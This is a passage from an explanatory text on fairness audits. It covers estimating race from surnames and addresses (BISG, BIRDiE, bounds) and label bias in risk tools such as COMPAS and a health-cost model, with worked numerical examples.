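Estimating race doesn't avoid either objection. Applicants can decline to state their race, but they can't stop an auditor from estimating it from their surname, and that estimate is less accurate than their own answer.

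### Combining a surname with an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses census tables that show how people with each surname describe their race, and where people of each race live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, trace it to research on racial disparities in health care. For someone with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is

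*P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)*

Here *P(r | s)* is the share of people with that surname who belong to race *r*, and *P(g | r)* is the share of all people of race *r* who live in that area. The denominator adds up the same product for every race *r′*, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Take an applicant whose surname is 40 percent Black and 60 percent white, in a country with only those two groups.

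| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the group living in the area | 3 per 100,000 | 1 per 100,000 |
| Product | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Product divided by the total, 1.8 | 67% | 33% |

Based on the surname alone, the applicant is probably white. Adding the address makes the applicant more likely to be Black, even though most of the neighbors may be white. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million white residents, and the area has 1,200 Black and 2,000 white residents, then a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live there, so the address is evidence that the applicant is Black. An auditor who multiplied the surname probabilities by the area's racial makeup, instead of by each group's likelihood of living there, would count the country's larger white population twice, because the surname probabilities already reflect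 it.

A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name by multiplying each product by *P(f | r)*, the share of people of race *r* who have first name *f*. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the products become 2.4 and 0.6, and the probability that the applicant is Black rises to 80 percent. If it is twice as common among white people, the probability falls to 50 percent.

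Multiplying the figures is valid only if surname and address are independent among people of the same race. This is often untrue, because relatives tend to live near each other. Suppose a large white family with the applicant's surname has settled in the area, so that 3 in every 100,000 white people with that surname live there instead of 1. The products are then 1.2 and 1.8, and the correct probability is 40 percent, not 67. Broad racial categories cause the same problem. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a high income.

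BISG also requires census tables that accurately represent the people in the audit. The census undercounts minorities, people move after it is taken, and loan applicants are not a random sample of the population. Even so, McCartan and colleagues report that the probabilities are generally accurate and well calibrated, meaning that about 67 percent of the people given a 67 percent probability of being Black describe themselves as Black.

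Even a calibrated probability can be a poor guide to an individual's race. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, explain that Black and white Americans share many surnames, largely because of slavery, so names identify Hispanic and Asian Americans better than Black or white Americans. In records of pandemic loans to small businesses, where borrowers had stated their race, BISG made more than two errors for every Black borrower it correctly identified.

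The CFPB nonetheless used BISG in a series of auto-lending cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Xin and colleagues note that insurance regulators have since considered inferring race when insurers don't have it, in Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and in a New York circular letter.

### How errors shrink a gap

Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants. An auditor sorts the applicants by estimated race. Of those labeled Black, 70 percent are Black, and of those labeled white, 95 percent are white. If the errors are random, so that mislabeled applicants fare as well as others of their own race, the auditor finds these approval rates:

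*labeled Black: 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 80 = 66 percent*

*labeled white: 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 79 percent*

The measured gap is 13 points, although the true gap is 20. This error can change whether a system passes the four-fifths rule. The true impact ratio is 0.75 (60/80), which fails, but the measured ratio is 0.84 (66/79), which passes.

Labels can be highly accurate overall and still understate the gap. If an auditor labels 100 applicants Black and 900 white, and gets 70 of the first group and 855 of the second right, the labels are 92.5 percent accurate, but the measured gap is about a third smaller than the true one.

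With two groups and random errors, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one less than the sum of the two purities. Here that is 20 × (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 13 points. An auditor who knew the purities could divide 13 by 0.65 to recover the true gap of 20 points, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise. This method assumes that errors are random, but in real audits they are not.

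### Why real errors are not random

BISG is most likely to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white neighborhoods, which tend to be richer, and white people who live in mostly Black neighborhoods, which tend to be poorer. Both groups may differ from other people of their race in income and credit history. The next table uses the same 1,000 applicants, labels and true approval rates of 60 and 80 percent, and changes only which applicants the lender approves.

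| Label | Actual race | Applicants | Approved, random errors | Approved, errors follow wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 70 | 42 | 35 |
| Black | White | 30 | 24 | 15 |
| White | Black | 45 | 27 | 34 |
| White | White | 855 | 684 | 693 |
| **Measured gap** | | | **13 points** | **31 points** |

In the last column, everyone labeled Black lives in a poorer area and has a 50 percent chance of approval, whatever their race. The Black applicants whom the auditor missed live in richer areas and are approved more often. The measured gap is now 1.5 times as large as the true gap, although the labels are just as accurate as before.

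Auditors who assign each person to one racial group in this way use what statisticians call a thresholded estimator. They choose a cutoff, assign a race to everyone whose probability reaches it, and drop the others. The applicant with a 67 percent probability of being Black counts as Black under a 50 percent cutoff but is dropped from the audit under an 80 percent one. Chen and colleagues analyzed this method in 2019. According to Xin and colleagues' summary of their results, the measured disparity is highly sensitive to the cutoff, and the auditor cannot determine the right cutoff from the data.

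The weighted estimator avoids the cutoff. It counts the same applicant as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. If *Yᵢ* is 1 when the lender approves applicant *i* and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢᵣ* is the applicant's probability of belonging to race *r*, then

*estimated approval rate for race r = Σ Yᵢ pᵢᵣ / Σ pᵢᵣ*

This looks like an honest way to handle uncertainty, but it has a bias of its own. Imagine one neighborhood with two surnames, each belonging to 100 applicants. Of the applicants with the first surname, 80 are Black, and of those with the second, 20 are. The lender approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants under both names. The auditor sees 64 approvals for the first surname and 76 for the second. The weighted estimates are

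*Black: (0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 76) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 66.4 percent*

*white: (0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 76) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 73.6 percent*

The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 7, even though every probability is correct. The method spreads the approvals for each surname evenly over its bearers, as if a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same surname had the same chance. Chen and colleagues proved that, with two groups and a large sample, the bias is

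*bias = −average of Cov(Y, R | surname, area) / P(R = r)*

The covariance measures how much approval still varies with race among people with the same surname and area. *R* is 1 for members of race *r* and 0 for everyone else. For Black applicants in the example, the covariance is −0.032 for each surname. Half of the 200 applicants are Black, so the estimate is too high by 0.032/0.5 = 0.064, or 6.4 points.

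The weighted estimator therefore understates a gap when Black applicants fare worse than white applicants with the same surname and area, which is what a discrimination audit is meant to find. It can overstate the gap if a lender favors Black applicants within each area, perhaps under an affirmative-action program, but approves fewer people in mostly Black areas. With mortgage data, researchers can compare BISG results with results based on self-reported race, and Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies that found errors in both directions.

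Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG understated the gap in small-business loan approval rates between Black and non-Black applicants by 43 percent. They studied applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online loan marketplace. The approval rate for non-Black applicants was 1.3 percentage points higher than for Black applicants when the researchers estimated race with BISG, and 2.3 points higher when they used a better measure of race.

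Lendio's data lacked self-reported race, so the better measure came from photographs. The researchers matched about 12,000 applicants to photographs on LinkedIn, trained a program to classify faces as Black or non-Black, and had people review the results. They checked this measure against the pandemic loan records in which borrowers had stated their race. Its correlation with self-reported race was 0.87, compared with 0.52 for BISG. Greenwald and colleagues do not regard any of these measures as the truth. They argue that a photograph may come closer to perceived race, although that matters less for an online application if nobody at the lender sees the applicant's face.

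Greenwald and colleagues suggest that the understatement may arise because lenders respond to the audit itself. A lender that expects regulators to use BISG can narrow the measured gap by approving more people with a high estimated probability of being Black, some of whom are white. This does not help Black applicants who have ambiguous surnames and live in white neighborhoods. The understatement was greater at traditional lenders than at financial-technology companies, which the researchers suggest may have less incentive to respond this way because regulators watch them less closely. But random errors in estimating race also shrink the measured gap, so a 43 percent understatement does not by itself show that any lender was gaming the measure.

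Greenwald and colleagues also estimate what would happen if regulators used actual race. Lenders would make more loans to Black borrowers, but lending would shift toward richer, better-educated areas with fewer Black households. Closing the gap between races could therefore increase inequality among Black borrowers.

### Adding controls

Auditors usually use a regression to adjust the raw gap between races for income, credit history and other legitimate factors. Xin and colleagues examine what happens when an auditor treats estimated race as actual race in that regression.

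In the simplest case, with no other variables, the expected result is the matrix version of the arithmetic above:

*(66, 79) = [0.70 0.30; 0.05 0.95] × (60, 80)*

Each row of the matrix gives the true makeup of one labeled group, so each group's estimated rate is a weighted average of the true rates. With more than two groups, labeling errors can create a gap between groups whose true rates are equal. Suppose Hispanic and white applicants both have an 80 percent approval rate, but a fifth of those labeled Hispanic are Black, and Black applicants have a 60 percent approval rate. The measured rate for applicants labeled Hispanic is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 percent, which is 3 points below the rate for applicants labeled white.

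Adjusting for income does not necessarily remove the errors in estimated race that are correlated with wealth. Xin and colleagues tested this by linking North Carolina voter records, which contain self-reported race, to auto insurance premiums by ZIP code. The errors varied with the racial composition and economic conditions of each ZIP code. Even after the researchers added controls, the errors remained correlated with the part of the premium that the regression could not explain. A disparity could therefore look smaller or larger with estimated race than with self-reported race.

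### Surnames as an instrument

A better name-and-address model would reduce these errors but not necessarily remove the bias, since the weighted estimator failed above even with correct probabilities. McCartan and colleagues keep BISG and change how the auditor combines its probabilities with the outcomes. Their method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), treats the surname as an instrument, which is a variable that carries information about the quantity of interest and is related to the outcome only through that quantity.

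The example with two surnames shows why this helps. Call the unknown approval rates *B* for Black applicants and *W* for white applicants. If the surname itself makes no difference to a decision, the auditor can write

*0.8B + 0.2W = 64*

*0.2B + 0.8W = 76*

The only solution is *B* = 60 and *W* = 80, the true rates. The calculation doesn't use anyone's race. Real data contain thousands of surnames, and each one adds an equation, so the variety of names helps the method.

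BIRDiE can solve this problem for millions of people. It starts with a guess at the approval rates and uses each decision to revise the applicant's race probability. If the guess is 60 percent for Black applicants and 80 percent for others, an applicant with an 80 percent probability of being Black moves up to 89 percent if refused, because refusals are more common among Black applicants, and down to 75 percent if approved. The program then recalculates the approval rates from the revised probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The differences between surnames are enough to determine the approval rates as long as the assumption holds, so the method isn't circular, even though it uses the disparity to guess race and race to measure the disparity.

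The assumption is that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share the other recorded characteristics. It fails if, for example, a loan officer turns down people because their surnames sound Black, whatever their race. BIRDiE would then attribute the effect of the name to the applicants' race. The assumption can also fail when a racial category is too broad, as with the surname Gupta. McCartan and colleagues offer a way to allow for this using information on how surnames relate to narrower ethnic groups.

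In a test on North Carolina voters, whose race and party are both on record, the true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular BISG method estimated the gap at 16.8 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.8. BIRDiE's result is impressive, but party registration is an easier case than lending in one respect, because voters choose their own party, while a loan decision may be made by someone who has read the applicant's name.

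The researchers then applied BIRDiE to US tax returns, which do not record race. They found that Black and Hispanic filers claim the mortgage interest deduction far less often than white and Asian filers, and that differences in homeownership explain only part of this gap.

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, adapt the idea to loan approvals with a simpler calculation. Two of the three work only at Stratyfy, a company in New York, and the third has a post there too. Their main estimator is an ordinary regression of decisions on race probabilities. It finds the approval rates *βᵣ* that minimize

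*Σ (Yᵢ − Σ pᵢᵣ βᵣ)²*

where the inner sum runs over races and the outer one over applicants. For the two surnames, this gives the same answer as the pair of equations.

If the probabilities come from BISG, however, this estimator requires more than BIRDiE does. Among people of the same race, neither surname nor address may be related to approval. A lender that approves fewer people in poor neighborhoods breaks that condition. Suppose everyone has the same surname, and the probabilities of 80 and 20 percent come from two neighborhoods instead. The first is poorer, and the lender's approval rate there is 10 percentage points lower for each race. The auditor sees 54 approvals in the first neighborhood and 76 in the second, and the regression yields a gap of 37 points. The true gap is 26 points, since the lender approves 52 of the 100 Black applicants and 78 of the 100 white applicants.

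Fisher and colleagues cite a simulation by Pace that had the same problem. The regression measured a racial gap in fees correctly when the simulated lender set fees by race, but not when it set them by neighborhood income. As a remedy, Fisher and colleagues estimate race from the surname alone, which makes the assumption easier to satisfy but the result less precise. They also adjust the starting probabilities for income, because loan applicants differ from the general population.

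In partly simulated data built from 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, their approach cut the typical error in the Black–white impact ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The larger error came from a weighted estimator that used the standard starting probabilities, so the improvement reflects both the new estimator and the adjustment for income.

### Reporting a range

The weighted estimator is correct if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address, while the regression is correct if surname and address make no difference among people of the same race. An auditor who doubts both conditions can report bounds, the range of disparities consistent with the data.

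Kallus and colleagues developed this approach in a 2022 paper. According to Xin and colleagues, the paper treats the audit as a problem of combining datasets. One dataset links names and addresses to race, and another links them to decisions. No dataset links race to decisions, so the auditor works out every relationship between race and decisions that is consistent with both datasets.

The two surnames with 64 and 76 approvals show how wide the range can be. Among the 100 people with the first surname, 20 are white, so at least 44 of the 64 approvals, and possibly all of them, went to Black applicants. Among people with the second surname, the lender could have approved any number of the 20 Black applicants. Altogether, the lender approved between 44 and 84 of the 100 Black applicants, and the rest of the 140 approvals went to white applicants. The white approval rate could be anywhere from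 52 points higher than the Black rate to 28 points lower.

That range is too wide to support any conclusion. More informative surnames would narrow it, but more applicants would not. If 95 percent of applicants with the first surname and 5 percent with the second were Black, the same lender would approve 61 applicants with the first surname and 79 with the second, and the gap would lie between 8 and 28 percentage points. The auditor could then conclude that white applicants had the higher approval rate, without assuming anything about how race, names and decisions are related except that the probabilities are accurate.

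In a study of tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't record taxpayers' race, Elzayn and colleagues assumed only the direction of two relationships. In the lending example, the first assumption would be that Black applicants fare worse than white applicants with the same estimated probability of being Black, which makes the weighted estimate too low. The second would be that, among applicants of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black fare worse, which makes the regression estimate too high. Both assumptions hold in the example with two neighborhoods, where the true gap of 26 points lies between the weighted estimate of 13 and the regression estimate of 37.

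With this method, Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it did not use race to select whom to audit. Checking the two assumptions requires knowing the actual race of at least some of the people. If the assumptions hold, the missing race data make only the size of the disparity uncertain, since even the lowest estimate is far above equal rates.

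## Fairness measures when the recorded outcome is itself biased

Auditors usually compare a system's errors across racial groups by checking its predictions against the recorded outcome, which is the event developers train the system to predict, such as a re-arrest. If police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group, the standard fairness measures can indicate bias in an accurate tool or fail to detect it in a biased one.

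### What the measures compare

Suppose a court uses a tool that gives each defendant a risk score and flags those above a cutoff. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the main ways to compare how the tool treats two groups.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Needs an outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (statistical parity) | Share of people the tool flags | No |
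| Equal false positive rates | Share flagged among people without the recorded outcome | Yes |
| Equal false negative rates | Share not flagged among people with the recorded outcome | Yes |
| Equal precision (predictive parity) | Share with the recorded outcome among people flagged | Yes |
| Calibration | Share with the recorded outcome among people with the same score | Yes |

Precision can differ between groups even when scores are perfectly calibrated in both. For example, if the cutoff is 50 percent and most flagged people score 55 percent in one group and 90 percent in the other, precision will differ by about 35 points.

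Selection rates are calculated without outcome records, so errors in those records can't distort them. But as in the earlier example of applicants with thin credit files, a lender can approve equal shares of two groups and still make more mistakes about applicants from one group.

Every measure in the table is also subject to chance. Ferrara criticizes auditors for comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, which produces false alarms in small groups. If a lender approves applicants of every race with a probability of 60 percent, the approval rate in a group of 20 will still be 45 percent or less, low enough to fail the four-fifths rule, about one time in eight. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and show when it is too small to support a conclusion.

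### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova derives an identity that links four of these quantities. Let *p* be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members with the recorded outcome. Let *PPV* be the tool's precision, *FPR* its false positive rate and *FNR* its false negative rate. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *p(1 − FNR)N*. For each person it flags correctly, it flags *(1 − PPV)/PPV* people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *(1 − p)N* people without the outcome gives

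*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

Suppose the tool has a precision of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in both groups. If the base rate is 50 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other, the false positive rates must be 40 and 27 percent. The developer can equalize these rates only by letting precision or the false negative rate differ between the groups. The same constraint applied to COMPAS, where the recorded re-arrest rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Because its precision was about equal for both groups, its false positive and false negative rates could not both be equal across them.

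Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They ask for calibration within each group, and for people with the same outcome to have the same average score whatever their group. Let *y* be the average score of people with the recorded outcome and *x* the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

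*p = p·y + (1 − p)·x*

which rearranges to *p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x*. If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means perfect prediction. Otherwise, the base rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a tool that nearly meets all of them must be nearly perfect or face nearly equal base rates.

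These proofs apply to whatever outcome the auditor uses. In practice *p* is the recorded base rate, and a difference in it between groups may come entirely from how officials collect the records.

### When police miss more offenders in one group

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who reoffend. Police re-arrest only reoffenders, 200 in group A and 300 in group B. A tool flags exactly the 400 reoffenders in each group, so it makes no mistakes. But an auditor who judges it by re-arrests would count 200 false positives in group A and 100 in group B.

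| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People not re-arrested | 800 | 700 |
| Flagged but not re-arrested | 200 | 100 |
| **Apparent false positive rate** | **25%** | **14.3%** |
| Apparent precision | 50% | 75% |
| True false positive rate | 0% | 0% |

The perfect tool looks biased against group A, the less policed group, because the auditor counts reoffenders who were not caught as false positives. Acting on this finding would do harm. The developer could equalize the apparent false positive rates by flagging another 75 people in group B, none of whom will commit a crime.

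The opposite mistake occurs if the developer calibrates the tool to re-arrest. If the tool can still identify the true reoffenders, it scores them at their chances of re-arrest, which are 50 percent in group A and 75 percent in group B. A court that detains everyone above 60 percent would then detain all 400 reoffenders in B and none in A. A cruder tool that could not tell individuals apart would score everyone in A at 20 percent and everyone in B at 30 percent, although the true risk is 40 percent in both groups. An auditor checking calibration against re-arrests would find nothing wrong with either tool.

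This fault is label bias, in which the gap between the recorded outcome and the construct differs by race. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared it with the better-known problem of having too few members of a disadvantaged group in the training data. In seven datasets, they removed some or all of the group's members from the training data, or changed some of its favorable labels to unfavorable ones, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation caused less discrimination than researchers commonly assume. Label bias could be far more damaging, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. The unaltered data were an imperfect standard, because one of the datasets was COMPAS, and any bias already in its re-arrest records was also in the test data.

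### Outcomes that nobody records

Even if police caught every reoffender, the records would not show whether people a judge detained would have reoffended if released. This is the selective labels problem. It differs from label bias, in which the recorded outcome is wrong.

Suppose each group again has 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom would reoffend if released. A tool flags 500 people in each group, including 300 of the future reoffenders, so its actual false positive rate is 33 percent (200/600) in both. Judges release everyone in group A. In group B they detain 300 of the flagged defendants, chosen at random. Of the 200 flagged people they release in B, 120 reoffend and 80 don't. Of the 500 unflagged people, 100 reoffend and 400 don't. Among released defendants, the false positive rate in B is 17 percent (80/480), half the rate in A. The false negative rate in B appears to be 45 percent,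 but is actually 25 percent in both groups.

Precision stays at 60 percent in this example only because the judges chose at random. If they had detained the flagged defendants who seemed most dangerous in court, precision among those released would have fallen too. An auditor can try to use the behavior of similar people who were released to estimate what the detained defendants would have done, but this works only if the records contain whatever the judges noticed. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they decline.

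### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of label bias comes from health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied the commercial model mentioned earlier, which selected patients for extra care. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply models of this type to about 200 million people a year. The study did not name the model or its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

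The researchers used data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, with self-reported race. The hospital offered patients with complex needs a program with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It automatically identified patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The model predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and did not use race.

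The model was well calibrated for cost. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who used cost, the developer's own outcome, would have approved the model.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. The difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30 percent difference in mortality.

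This is because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that problems with transport, work and child care may contribute, as may distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

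The researchers measured the effect on selection by simulating a program that replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the cutoff were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers also tested different labels by training three new models in the same way, without race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospitalizations), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Among the patients with the highest scores, 14.1 percent were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7 percent under the chronic-condition model. The increase is smaller than in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual conditions and the new model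 had to predict them. Changing the label was a disadvantage only if the goal was to find expensive patients. The patients ranked highest by the chronic-condition model accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the total-cost model.

Human review did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9 percent.

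The hospital had a better label available because it had measured patients' health separately from their bills. Biological measures helped because health is partly biological, and a blood test for diabetes doesn't depend on how much an insurer has paid. No laboratory test can measure creditworthiness or dangerousness. The hospital also had records for patients outside the program, so selective labels were less of a problem than they are in courts. The new label was still a proxy, since the sickest patients are not necessarily those who would benefit most from the program.

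When several labels are available, data analysis can help choose among them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a measure called AEquity to this choice. Among patients whom a total-cost model rated high-risk, AEquity differed between Black and white patients by 0.47. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the method can only compare labels an auditor already has.

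### How wrong would the records have to be?

When no better label exists, an auditor can use sensitivity analysis to find how much error in the existing label would change the audit's conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) apply this method to risk assessment tools in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They call people who reoffend without being re-arrested "hidden recidivists" and write *α* for their share of a group. The auditor chooses a value of *α*, then calculates every false positive rate consistent with that value and the records.

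Let *f* be the share of the group that the tool flagged but police did not re-arrest, and *u* the share with neither a flag nor a re-arrest. If the tool flagged all the hidden recidivists, they are not really false positives, and the true rate is as low as it can be. If it flagged none of them, the true rate is as high as it can be. As long as *α* is no larger than *f* or *u*,

*(f − α)/(f + u − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ f/(f + u − α)*

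In group A of the earlier example, *f* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.6. If the auditor correctly guesses that *α* is 0.2, the true values lie between 0 and 33 percent for the false positive rate, between 50 and 100 percent for precision, and between 0 and 50 percent for the false negative rate. These ranges are too wide to distinguish the perfect tool from a poor one.

Fogliato and colleagues used this method to test a popular defense of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates merely reflect unequal rates of reoffending. They assumed that Black defendants' records were complete and that enough white reoffenders had escaped arrest to make the true rates equal, which required an *α* of 0.12 for white defendants. The racial gaps in error rates grew under most ways of dividing these hidden reoffenders between high and low scores. If the tool had mostly given them low scores, it missed a larger share of white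 reoffenders than the recorded 48 percent. A tool can therefore fail fairness measures even when base rates are equal, although equal base rates make it possible to satisfy them all.

The finding that COMPAS was calibrated is fragile. One standard test would have given the opposite result if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being caught. That is a worst case, since police have no reason to miss only people with one score. But when Fogliato and colleagues limited uncaught reoffenders to about a tenth of all reoffenders at any score, the number needed rose only to 30.

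A tool that researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. This apparent bias would disappear if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest while police caught every Black reoffender. A developer who lowered white people's scores to correct the tool might therefore introduce a bias.

The conclusions depend on what the auditor assumes. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) presents a general program for such analyses, which reproduces the bounds of Fogliato and colleagues and makes it easy to vary the assumptions. It warns that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. An auditor who assumes that everyone within a group has the same chance of arrest gets much narrower bounds, but the data cannot confirm this assumption.

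### Causes of the recorded outcome

Another approach is to model what causes the recorded outcome. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, cites Mhasawade and colleagues among the researchers who study how fairness measures change under different assumptions about how a proxy relates to the intended outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use a causal model to show that adding accurate information can make a risk tool worse.

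In this model, both a person's behavior and the policing of their neighborhood cause arrests. For example, two neighborhoods might each have 100 people who commit a crime every year and 100 who never do. If police catch a quarter of the offenders in the first and three quarters in the second, the people with no arrest last year include 75 offenders in the first neighborhood and 25 in the second.

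| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders without an arrest | 75 | 25 |
| Non-offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of offending this year | 43% | 20% |
| Chance of arrest this year | 11% | 15% |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence where police catch most offenders. Residents of the heavily policed neighborhood are therefore less likely to offend than people elsewhere with the same record, but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests would learn to give them higher risk scores. Removing neighborhood from the model's inputs would make it worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

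Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude from this that developers should exclude a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Developers can measure the first correlation in the data, but they can't measure the second directly because the true outcome isn't recorded.

The researchers illustrated the difficulty with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. They trained models to predict re-arrest, with and without information on whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to.

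They tested the idea more directly on a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues, which includes both cost and health. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients at every program size. Removing features such as past spending reduced the harm of using cost as the label, even though the model still predicted cost.

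### Does the score predict race better than merit?

Coston turns discriminant validity, described earlier, into a statistical test. To pass, a model must predict its intended outcomes better than it predicts an "impermissible" one, such as race. The test has four steps.

1. The auditor chooses one or more acceptable proxies and an impermissible outcome.
2. For each of them, the auditor converts the model's scores into probabilities of that outcome, using data set aside for the purpose.
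3. The auditor calculates how far each probability was from what happened, a quantity called the loss.
4. A statistical test determines whether the loss is reliably larger for the impermissible outcome. If so, the model passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, and a larger sample might change it.

Coston tried this on a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admissions test scores and college grades. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which it predicted better than any other outcome for 91 percent of the people in the data.

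That figure is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because race is easier to guess than grades in these data. Coston uses the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Since 93 percent of people are white, giving everyone a 93 percent chance of being white produces a loss of −ln 0.93, or 0.07, for each white person. Half of the students have above-median first-year grades, so an uninformed guess about grades has a loss of 0.69. Even random scores would therefore seem to predict race better than they predict grades for most people. Coston's second step corrects for scores on the wrong scale, but not for race being easier to guess.

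The AUC is stronger evidence against the model because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar, and 0.63 for first-year grades, which the model was trained to predict. The evidence against a second model, which the developer trained to conceal race, is weaker. That model also failed the test, but its scores were less correlated with race than with grades, and it may have failed because of the racial makeup of the data.

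Passing the test would be only weak evidence that the label is a good measure of crime. In the COMPAS data, the test for race narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston points out that a slightly lower value would not have made re-arrest a good proxy for crime. In the two-group example, the tool calibrated to re-arrest could also pass because it predicts re-arrest well, but it would still treat group B as riskier.

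### An experiment with known errors

Researchers can test how label bias affects a fairness measure by deliberately corrupting correct labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, using models that outline objects in images. They took 30,000 photographs of faces with hand-drawn outlines, shrank a proportion of the women's outlines, left the men's unchanged, and trained models on the result. They scored each model by dividing the area where its outline and the label overlapped by the total area the two covered together.

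When Parikh and colleagues shrank half of the outlines of women's faces used as labels, the gap between men's and women's scores was 11.4 percentage points measured against those altered labels. When they shrank three quarters, the gap was 10.0 points, so the model appeared to have become fairer. Measured against the correct outlines, the gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points. The model had learned to draw women's faces too small, which made it agree with more of the faulty labels. The researchers call this the "biased ruler effect".

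They also developed an audit that doesn't need correct labels. They train a model on four fifths of the images, use it to outline the rest, and repeat this until they have a model's outline for every image. They then count the pixels where the model confidently disagrees with the label. With undamaged outlines, the rate of suspected errors was about 3 percent for both sexes. When half of the women's outlines were too small, the rate rose to 15 percent for women and hardly changed for men. The audit also correctly identified the direction of the error.

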